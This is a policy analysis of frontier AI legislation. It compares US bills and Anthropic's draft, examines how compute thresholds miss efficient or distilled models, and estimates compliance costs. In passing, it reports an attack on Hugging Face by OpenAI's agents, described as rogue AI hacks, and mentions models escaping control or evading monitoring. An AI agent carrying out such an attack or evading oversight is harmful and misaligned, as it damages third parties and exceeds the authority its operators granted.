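*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) uses compute as the first filter, then company size to set the extent of a company's obligations. The bill counts spending on development, training, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how a company treats it in its accounts or tax returns, which makes it harder to get into a lower tier through clever bookkeeping.

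The funded laboratory from the comparison of state laws would face stricter requirements under this bill than under California's. It spends $2 billion a year on research, so it would need a framework and a yearly audit if its revenue over three years passed $50 million. The efficient company, still below the compute threshold, would have no duties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If algorithmic progress let more companies reach the frontier below 10^26, only Congress could extend the requirements to them.

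Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, they would have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic, which nobody knows how to do reliably. In a statement from Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, argues that a competitive market of accountable verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But according to PolicyRisk, licensed verifiers would get broad immunity from lawsuits, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license, and the developer would still be its customer.

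That makes the Under Secretary's office very important. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions and gives it 180 days to write its main rules.

The bill's power to suspend or restrict models is more carefully designed. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. The Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. A developer that defies an order can be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, so ignoring a 45-day order could lead to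 a $450 million fine for one violation.

The July bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the government could not have openly used export controls for that purpose, though it might have claimed a different reason.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, but unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill, according to Hashim and colleagues.

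Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It comes closest to licensing, because an advanced model would need approval before release. Independent verifiers would test the model. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

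Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before release and before companies used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or require human oversight of its research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a floor that states may build on. One of the bill's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican.

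Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which Politico published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

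| | FRONTIER (July) | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Advanced models | Frontier models | Frontier models |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside companies | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Not required, but models must meet federal standards | Not required |
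| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce, for up to 90 days at a time | The government, including by refusing approval | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Stronger state laws on frontier models | Overridden | Kept | Kept | Overridden |

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes letting evaluators certify themselves. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also objects to the court procedure. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the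 model available.

A company that had recently lost access to its own products for nearly three weeks had good reason to want a judge involved, and a court is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary. But a judge who has to settle every technical question from scratch may take weeks, and under this draft the model can stay on the market during that time. FRONTIER addresses the same concern by letting the Secretary act first and requiring a justification soon afterwards. That order seems better when the danger is imminent, as long as the 45-day limit holds.

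Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was not precise enough, and that the company plans to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a statement in which Cimino also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see become law. Mowshowitz replied that a company's draft becomes the starting point for negotiation, so a weak one does damage even if the company would accept a stronger one.

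Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three congressional bills, but think it would start too slowly. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would lack the bill's federal standards, and possibly its evaluators, when deciding whether to halt a model.

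## How well does the filter still catch the most capable models?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and outsiders' estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

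California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. In 2024, Transformer defended such thresholds by pointing out that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. By 2026, however, a developer could advance the frontier with less than a fifth of the compute Epoch AI had estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

### What Anthropic's figures include

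SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so Kaplan's figure is relevant to the law only if it includes them too. It apparently does, because Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that the total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It is less clear whether Anthropic counted the compute that other models used to write training texts, which the European Commission would include.

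McCandlish also said that some of the models used well under 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Neither he nor Kaplan appears to have said which models were below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from hardware and prices, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above it, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it. He had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, which was at least three times too high if his new guess is right.

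Under SB 53, a single model above the threshold of 10^26 operations would make Anthropic a frontier developer and require it to have a safety framework. But the company would not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold. A rival whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable those models were.

Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the most capable models a threshold of 10^26 operations now misses, because most developers keep their totals secret. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the threshold may miss a smaller share of their models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on November 30 that the leading models used about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*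 (2026). That may be true of the largest ones, but Anthropic's figures show that several Claude models reached the frontier with less than a tenth as much.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is less clearly a failure of the compute threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold, IT之家 reports. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires deaths, injuries or enormous damage, so it could have excluded the attack even if the compute threshold had been lower. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead. That bill also started at 10^26, so it would not have covered a model below that either.

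### Why the same ability takes less compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had taken different tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6^t

An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. New models with that ability would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

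The sixfold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues say their estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The table shows how the result changes if the true rate is threefold or tenfold.

| Gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
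| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

Part of the uncertainty comes from which models are compared. If a developer used a huge amount of compute to make up for poor methods, the next model to match its results will look extremely efficient. Estimates based on such pairs will be higher than those based on the most efficient model of each year.

An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggests a much lower rate. They trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times over six years, or just under twofold a year.

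But Patel and Han tested only pre-training, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold. Many improvements help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A small experiment would not detect most of that gain, and a small developer would get little of it. A single yearly rate of efficiency improvement is therefore unlikely to fit both a university and Anthropic.

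Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. OpenAI has published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could account for some of the faster decline, so the figure does not directly measure the rate of efficiency gains.

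Reinforcement learning can also make a model's compute total a misleading guide to its capability. California and the EU count the operations this training uses, but a given number of them may add more ability than the same number used for further pre-training. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

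The legal count covers only training compute, so it leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. Dean Ball's 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that OpenAI's first reasoning models probably would not have met SB 1047's threshold, even though lawmakers had written the bill for the next generation of frontier models.

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a strong one. Suppose a model with 500 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. That takes 10^24 operations. A student with 50 billion parameters then trains on 20 trillion tokens, including those:

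6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission's method leaves out the compute used to make the strong model, so the total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly in this way, with the larger Mythos 5 as the strong model.

Ball's essay is mainly about a different problem, that developers can spread one training run over several data centers. This makes the run harder for outsiders to detect, though the total compute and the developer's obligations stay the same. If a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among four cloud companies, each sees only 3 × 10^25, and a rule requiring cloud companies to report runs above 10^26 would produce no reports. Large developers have ordinary reasons to spread their training, such as a shortage of electricity at any one site, so the practice is not evidence of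 evasion. Spreading a run is also technically difficult, because the sites have to keep exchanging parameter updates.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, so that it keeps covering the same ability, but also a reason to raise it, so that it spares small developers. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the same ability would take one thirty-sixth of the compute. Hardware prices would also have roughly halved, so the run would cost about $1 million. Lowering the threshold to keep covering that ability would then bring in universities and small start-ups, which Heim and Koessler wanted to spare, while leaving it at 10^26 would miss all of these $1 million runs.

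The right threshold depends on the danger. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it cost only $1 million to train, and many more people can afford to train one. To keep covering such models, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler add that the right level depends on conditions outside the model. Better DNA screening, for example, might justify a higher threshold for biological risk.

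Lawmakers who mainly want early warning of abilities nobody has seen before need to cover only the newest and strongest models, so they could let the threshold rise as training runs grow. Kaplan's disclosure makes a rising threshold harder to defend, because some models that advanced the frontier were not among the largest.

Ball concludes that thresholds will not last. Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that under any rule based on training compute, regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Lawmakers could do some of both with two thresholds, a low one that triggers only registration and a higher one that triggers testing. Under Heim and Koessler's matching principle, the low threshold could catch many harmless models without doing much damage.

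### Lowering or updating the number

Assembly Bill 1 would lower California's threshold to 10^25, which should bring in many Claude models now below it. Anthropic earlier called 10^26 a starting point, but has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. That makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's proposal as an attempt to burden rivals, although Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a start-up.

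The new coverage might not last. Suppose a frontier model used 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the lower threshold. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year, a developer could then match that model with 10^25 operations and avoid the law. Meanwhile, the number of harmless models above the threshold would grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Sacks wrote in October that a bill he attributed to Anthropic, with the same threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His warning would apply most strongly to a bill that put heavy duties on every company above the threshold, but AB 1 reserves its strongest duties for companies that also spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

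Any fixed compute threshold will need updating, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its threshold current. The legislature has to make any change, after a yearly recommendation from the California Department of Technology. If legislators acted on a January recommendation in September and the change took effect the following January, the evidence behind it would be a year old. If efficiency gains cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, the new threshold would already be six times too high.

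A regulator could act faster if it had the power to change the threshold, as the European Commission does. But companies that would benefit from a change might put pressure on it. The rules could also change while a developer was halfway through planning a training run.

Legislators could avoid both problems by writing a formula into the law, but any error in the formula would compound each year. Suppose the law divides a threshold of 10^26 by six each year, while the true annual gain is only threefold. After three years the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^23, eight times lower than the correct 3.7 × 10^24. It would cover a model with the training compute of Qwen3-8B, which the correct threshold would leave out.

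A relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest known run, needs no estimate of efficiency. It would rise with the largest runs, reaching 10^26 operations if the largest run reached 10^27, and so would miss capable models trained efficiently with less compute. SB 1047's cost condition would have worked similarly, because $100 million buys more compute each year.

### Counting more of the compute

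In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed leaving post-training out of the compute count. At the time, the most post-training compute they knew of in a typical model was about 14% of the pre-training compute. The laws that count all training no longer depend on that share staying small, but they may still miss some of the most capable models. If McCandlish's clarification is right, the Claude models were below 10^26 even with reinforcement learning included.

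Adding the parent model's compute to the student's total would let the filter catch distilled models. The student in the earlier example would inherit its parent's total, perhaps 3 × 10^26, and cross the threshold. So would every other student of the same parent, including a tiny one that only corrects spelling. A company that trained its model on outputs bought from a competitor could not calculate the total, because competitors rarely publish their compute.

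Inference compute is hard to include in a threshold because a developer can't always know in advance how much its model will use. The developer could count the maximum compute its model may use on one question, which would identify models designed to reason for a long time. But someone who downloads an open model can run it for longer or run many copies together.

### Pre-training loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should measure what compute achieves by comparing their models' perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next token. A model with a perplexity of two is as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Pachocki proposes limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand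 and monitor their models well enough.

A limit on loss would automatically account for better data and pre-training methods. If a new technique let a developer reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the limit would still cover the model. Kaplan, quoted in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute, but he also gives three reasons not to rely on it alone.

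Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after the loss is measured. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article by oaoage, gives Kaplan's examples, with scores from an index of general capability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

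A rule that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would catch GPT-4.5 and miss o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warns that a developer could raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Its loss would rise because it would predict ordinary text badly wherever a "Z" appeared, but it could still write software or plan an attack.

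His remaining concern is that if only pre-training has a limit, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic also points out that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

These are objections to a limit on development, but the first two also apply to a filter. Loss would also make a worse first filter than compute for other reasons. Its values depend on the test text and on how a developer splits it into tokens, so a regulator can't compare OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's unless both use the same test. A developer can forecast loss before training only from its own private experiments, whereas a cloud company can check a compute figure against its bills. Loss might work better as a second measure that regulators ask for once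 a company is on the register. oaoage reports that Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Testing more models

A capability test can find a dangerous model of any size, but regulators still have to choose which models to test. They could choose them with little extra testing by placing new models on Ho and colleagues' scale, using scores that developers and independent testers already publish. They could then examine any model that scores as high as one above the compute threshold. This would catch many efficient and distilled models that the threshold misses, because the scale measures ability however a model acquired it.

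A broad capability index would catch models that the compute threshold misses, but only after someone had published their scores, usually at release. A model that a company uses internally, or that a thief steals during training, might never get a score. Developers could also train a model to score badly. Kaplan thinks this would be harder than inflating loss, because a broad index covers many kinds of tasks and a developer would have to hide ability in most of them. The index might also miss a model with one narrow and dangerous skill.

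The November recommendations from the Governor of California would go further by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and release. If this testing applied to every company, no model would be exempt because of its compute, but the state would need far more evaluators. In the invented example of 1,020 models, the compute filter reduced the number of evaluations to 46. California has begun to organize a supply of outside evaluators through two recently signed laws. One creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and the other sets up a registry and standards for AI auditors. These laws are not evidence that there are yet enough evaluators to test every model.

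### Looking at the developer instead

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a trigger based on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, which would close the gap that Kaplan's figures revealed. Anthropic spends enough to exceed any likely threshold, so every Claude model would be covered, whether training it took 3 × 10^25 operations or 3 × 10^26. Nobody would have to decide which operations to include. The trigger should also stay useful longer than a compute threshold. A company that learns to train a model with a sixth of the compute will probably spend the savings on more experiments, so the compute behind each model may fall while the company's total spending keeps rising.

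Some of the danger also comes from how a company behaves, and a single model's training compute is a poor guide to that. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together. How many agents a company runs, what they can reach on the internet and who monitors them matter as much as the size of the model they share. Security matters too, because one weak system can let someone steal the parameters of every model a company has.

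In his 2024 essay, Ball accepted compute thresholds as a reasonable approximation of the models that the four largest AI companies would train over the following couple of years. If lawmakers really want to cover a few large companies, they can identify those companies more directly by their spending.

A spending test misses small companies with capable models, such as a hypothetical laboratory that distilled a model and spends $60 million a year on research. It also misses people who modify an open model or steal a closed one. As methods improve, more of the dangerous models may come from these groups. The test would probably catch a new ability when a leading company first develops it, but not when it spreads.

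A spending threshold can also cover the wrong companies. A carmaker could spend $2 billion a year on driverless vehicles without training a general-purpose model. Adding a low compute threshold would exclude it, and SB 27 does this by requiring both high spending and at least one model above 10^25. A leading developer is unlikely to fall outside the law because of the compute condition, since a single model is enough to meet it. SB 53's combination is riskier because a developer can stay outside the law by keeping all its models below 10^26.

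### Which misses would other layers catch?

If a developer is already subject to the rules because of a larger model, its general duties offer some protection against the risks of a model the threshold misses. For example, SB 53 would protect Anthropic staff who report serious dangers as long as one Claude model was above the threshold. The safeguards would be weaker for the smaller model, because no law would require a public report on it.

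If an efficient start-up has no model above the threshold, the best existing backstop is the European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold. The American federal testing framework is based on ability rather than compute, so it could cover the start-up's model, but only if the company volunteered it, and the test concerns hacking.

Sector rules would address some of the harm from a small model once another company builds it into a product. But no sector regulator would review a model that someone downloads to plan a cyberattack, and liability would do little for the victims if the model's developer was too small to pay damages.

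DNA screening is a later safeguard against biological misuse, because an attacker still needs physical materials. Cyberattacks have no equivalent checkpoint. If a developer below every threshold published the parameters of a model that was good at hacking, the remaining defense would be for potential targets to fix their software before attackers found the flaws.

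## Who bears the cost of layered rules, and how can it be reduced?

Lowering a compute threshold to cover efficient models also brings more companies under the law, and each added trigger creates more work for those already covered. The burden depends on how many developers cross each threshold and how much the duties cost them.

### Models and developers above each threshold

Epoch AI has searched for public models trained with at least 10^25 operations among recent releases from companies with enough chips, models with high benchmark scores and the most downloaded large models. Its list has 33 models from 12 developers, and the latest entries date from mid-2025. Epoch AI also names 22 other models that were probably, but not certainly, below the threshold.

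Many of the estimates are rough. When a developer had published a model's size and training data, or details of its hardware, the researchers calculated training compute from those. For some of the other models, they worked backwards from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute was known, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 12 are between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so with an error of that size, any of them could actually be below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26.

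Forecasters expected these numbers to grow quickly.

| Source | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list | Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain | 2 |
| Epoch AI's forecast | Start of 2027 | | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 |
| Epoch AI's forecast | Start of 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first forecasts the largest training run of each future year, which depends on investment, chip prices and how long training lasts. The researchers then assume that other models will be spread out below it much as they have been since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below. Investment in the largest computing cluster stalls at $30 billion in the low scenario and reaches about $1 trillion by 2030 in the high one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model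 Count* used the same historical database, so the two forecasts are not independent. If Epoch AI's median forecast grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would reach about 120 models at the end of 2028, about 50% more than the 81 in the other forecast.

Both figures could be too low for a threshold far below the frontier, because the database covers only "notable" models. In 2025, at least 324 models were probably trained with more than 10^23 operations, but only 156 counted as notable.

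The forecast for 10^26 now looks too high. Epoch AI's median scenario had training compute growing 4.6-fold a year, which would have brought the largest training run to about 4 × 10^27 by September 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knew of that month was still that of Grok 4, released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Developers may have kept larger runs secret, but Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests that compute grew more slowly than forecast, at least at one leading company.

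The number of companies covered is a better measure of burden than the number of models, since a company with five covered models needs only one legal department. On August 24, 2026, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 providers received one, but the Commission has not published the full list. Some of these providers may have no model above 10^25 FLOP, because the EU's basic duties start at a much lower threshold.

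### What it costs to cross a threshold

In 2024, Heim and Koessler priced a training run of 10^25 operations at $7 million and one of 10^26 at $70 million. If chips have kept improving at the rate they cited, those runs now cost about $3 million and $32 million.

A company that rents its chips may pay several times more. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose it achieves 40% of that speed in training and rents for $2 an hour:

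10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours, or about $14 million

A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI attributes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to that model, which would cost $25 million by the 2024 estimates and $50 million at the rental price. Both figures are consistent with his remark.

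These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final training run. Still, a start-up that has raised $50 million could afford to cross 10^25 FLOP, though it could barely attempt 10^26.

### What compliance costs

Official cost estimates for regulating frontier AI developers cover only the lightest duties. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies above the thresholds in President Biden's executive order. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total. That is about 333 hours per company, or $33,000 at $100 an hour. The department had a reason to keep its estimate low, but even ten times that sum would be only about 1% of what a company spends on a $32 million training run. The estimate did not include the cost of testing models for dangerous abilities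 or protecting them from theft, which is likely to be far higher.

Cost estimates for the EU's high-risk AI systems date from 2021, when the AI Act was only a proposal. The Commission expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance. The consultants who supported its assessment multiplied the hours each task would take by typical wages. They estimated a cost of about €29,000 per system for a company that did none of the required work already. They also estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,000 a year.

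The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, used the consultants' figures to warn that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. That is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance. The consultants objected that many companies already have a quality system. The firm that sells the hospital triage tool must have one anyway under medical-device law, so it would pay much less than €400,000, but a start-up selling its first hiring tool might have to create one from scratch.

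None of these figures reflects the final Act, and the technical standards that will determine much of the real cost are still unfinished. Companies' own predictions also deserve some caution, since Alvero and colleagues found that American banks estimated the cost of their rules to be much higher than their behavior implied.

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from small firms. Suppose a frontier law costs every covered company $2 million a year for lawyers, a safety framework and reports, plus $1 million to test each new model. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and one new model pays $3 million, or 6% of its revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue and eight new models pays $10 million, or 0.05% of its revenue, so the start-up's share is 120 times higher.

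Security is partly a fixed cost too, because a stolen model can do as much damage whether its developer had ten customers or ten million. But the work of monitoring users and investigating incidents grows with the number of customers. A law that mainly requires monitoring would therefore be easier on small developers than one that requires long documents from everyone.

How the start-up's $3 million compares with the cost of a run also depends on the threshold. It would about equal the lowest cost estimate for a run of 10^25 operations, but would be less than a tenth of the cost of a run of 10^26.

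### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks argues that a threshold of 10^25 is about 100 times lower than the compute behind the leading models, so it would impose costs on companies whose systems are much less capable. EconoTimes reports him as saying that well-funded laboratories could absorb those costs more easily than their smaller rivals. But in the October post quoted by 24/7 Wall St., he wrote that some ideas in the draft he attributed to Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in the kind of companies he wants to protect.

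Anthropic replies that a higher threshold would miss powerful models, and that its proposal is limited to large developers.

The gap is smaller than Sacks suggests. The largest publicly known training run used 50 times as much compute as the proposed threshold, and several Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times as much.

Sacks's claim about start-ups is partly right. By mid-2025, start-ups had reached the threshold, but only well-funded ones. Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, six were established companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. The other six, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection, were younger companies that had raised large sums from investors. Inflection supports his claim best. It reported almost exactly 10^25 operations for its 2023 model and had little revenue, though it had raised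 more than $1 billion.

That could change by the end of 2028. If each developer still had 2.75 covered models on average, as on Epoch AI's list, the projected 165 models would belong to about 60 developers, and the high estimate of 306 to about 111. Some of these developers would be much smaller than today's. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration even under the high forecast, because the region has thousands of start-ups, most of which build on other companies' models.

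A badly worded law could extend these costs to small companies. California's definition of a frontier model, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, counts compute from fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a court decided that this also includes the compute used to train the original model, a start-up that fine-tuned Meta's largest Llama 3 model could have that model's 3.8 × 10^25 operations added to its own total. This hardly matters at a threshold of 10^26, which few open models have reached, but a bill with the same wording and a threshold of 10^25 could cover many small companies. Some may already face compliance costs because of the uncertainty, as JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to catalogue every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute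 of each.

The counts support Anthropic's point about a higher threshold. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 23 were below 10^26, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Kaplan's figures show the same pattern continuing into 2026. Limiting the strictest duties to large developers also answers most of Sacks's objection, because a company like Inflection would be exempt. But it would be exempt however dangerous its model was, so Anthropic's proposal would cover more models from large companies and few from efficient start-ups. Fast-growing companies will also keep crossing the size limit unless legislators update it.

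If the law also has a strong test for company size, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP has little effect on small companies but covers many more of the big companies' models. That favors 10^25, provided the law is clear that a company fine-tuning someone else's model counts only its own compute.

### Burdens that come from the layers themselves

CSIS notes that deadlines for reporting incidents vary from law to law. A company covered by several laws may also have to decide whether the same event counts as an incident under each of them. If thieves copy the parameters of a covered model and nobody is hurt, the developer should tell the AI Office within five days under the Code, but it may not have to report the theft at all in California. Paying lawyers in several places to work out whether a report is due, while engineers are still trying to contain the damage, costs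 far more than filing the same report twice.

The definitions of compute differ too, so a developer near a threshold has to calculate separate totals for the EU and California. Definitions could also start to differ among the American states if California changes its own after a yearly review and New York and Illinois don't follow.

Laws also start to apply at different times. Huxiu points out that the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company may therefore have no EU duties for a model that it tests internally and never plans to release. California's law can apply from the start of training.

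Companies that build on a covered model bear some of the cost. A developer that spends $10 million on compliance and sells $2 billion of access to its models could pass all of it on to customers by raising prices 0.5%. Those customers may spend more than that on their own work, because they have to read the model's documentation, retest their products when the model changes, and keep records for their own regulators. If 2,000 business customers each spent 50 hours a year on this, the total would be 100,000 hours, or 20 times what the Commerce Department expected all frontier developers to spend on its reports. Much of this work is useful. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether an update has made its triage tool worse. But the work would go faster if every developer described its models in the same format.

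### The regulator's share of the work

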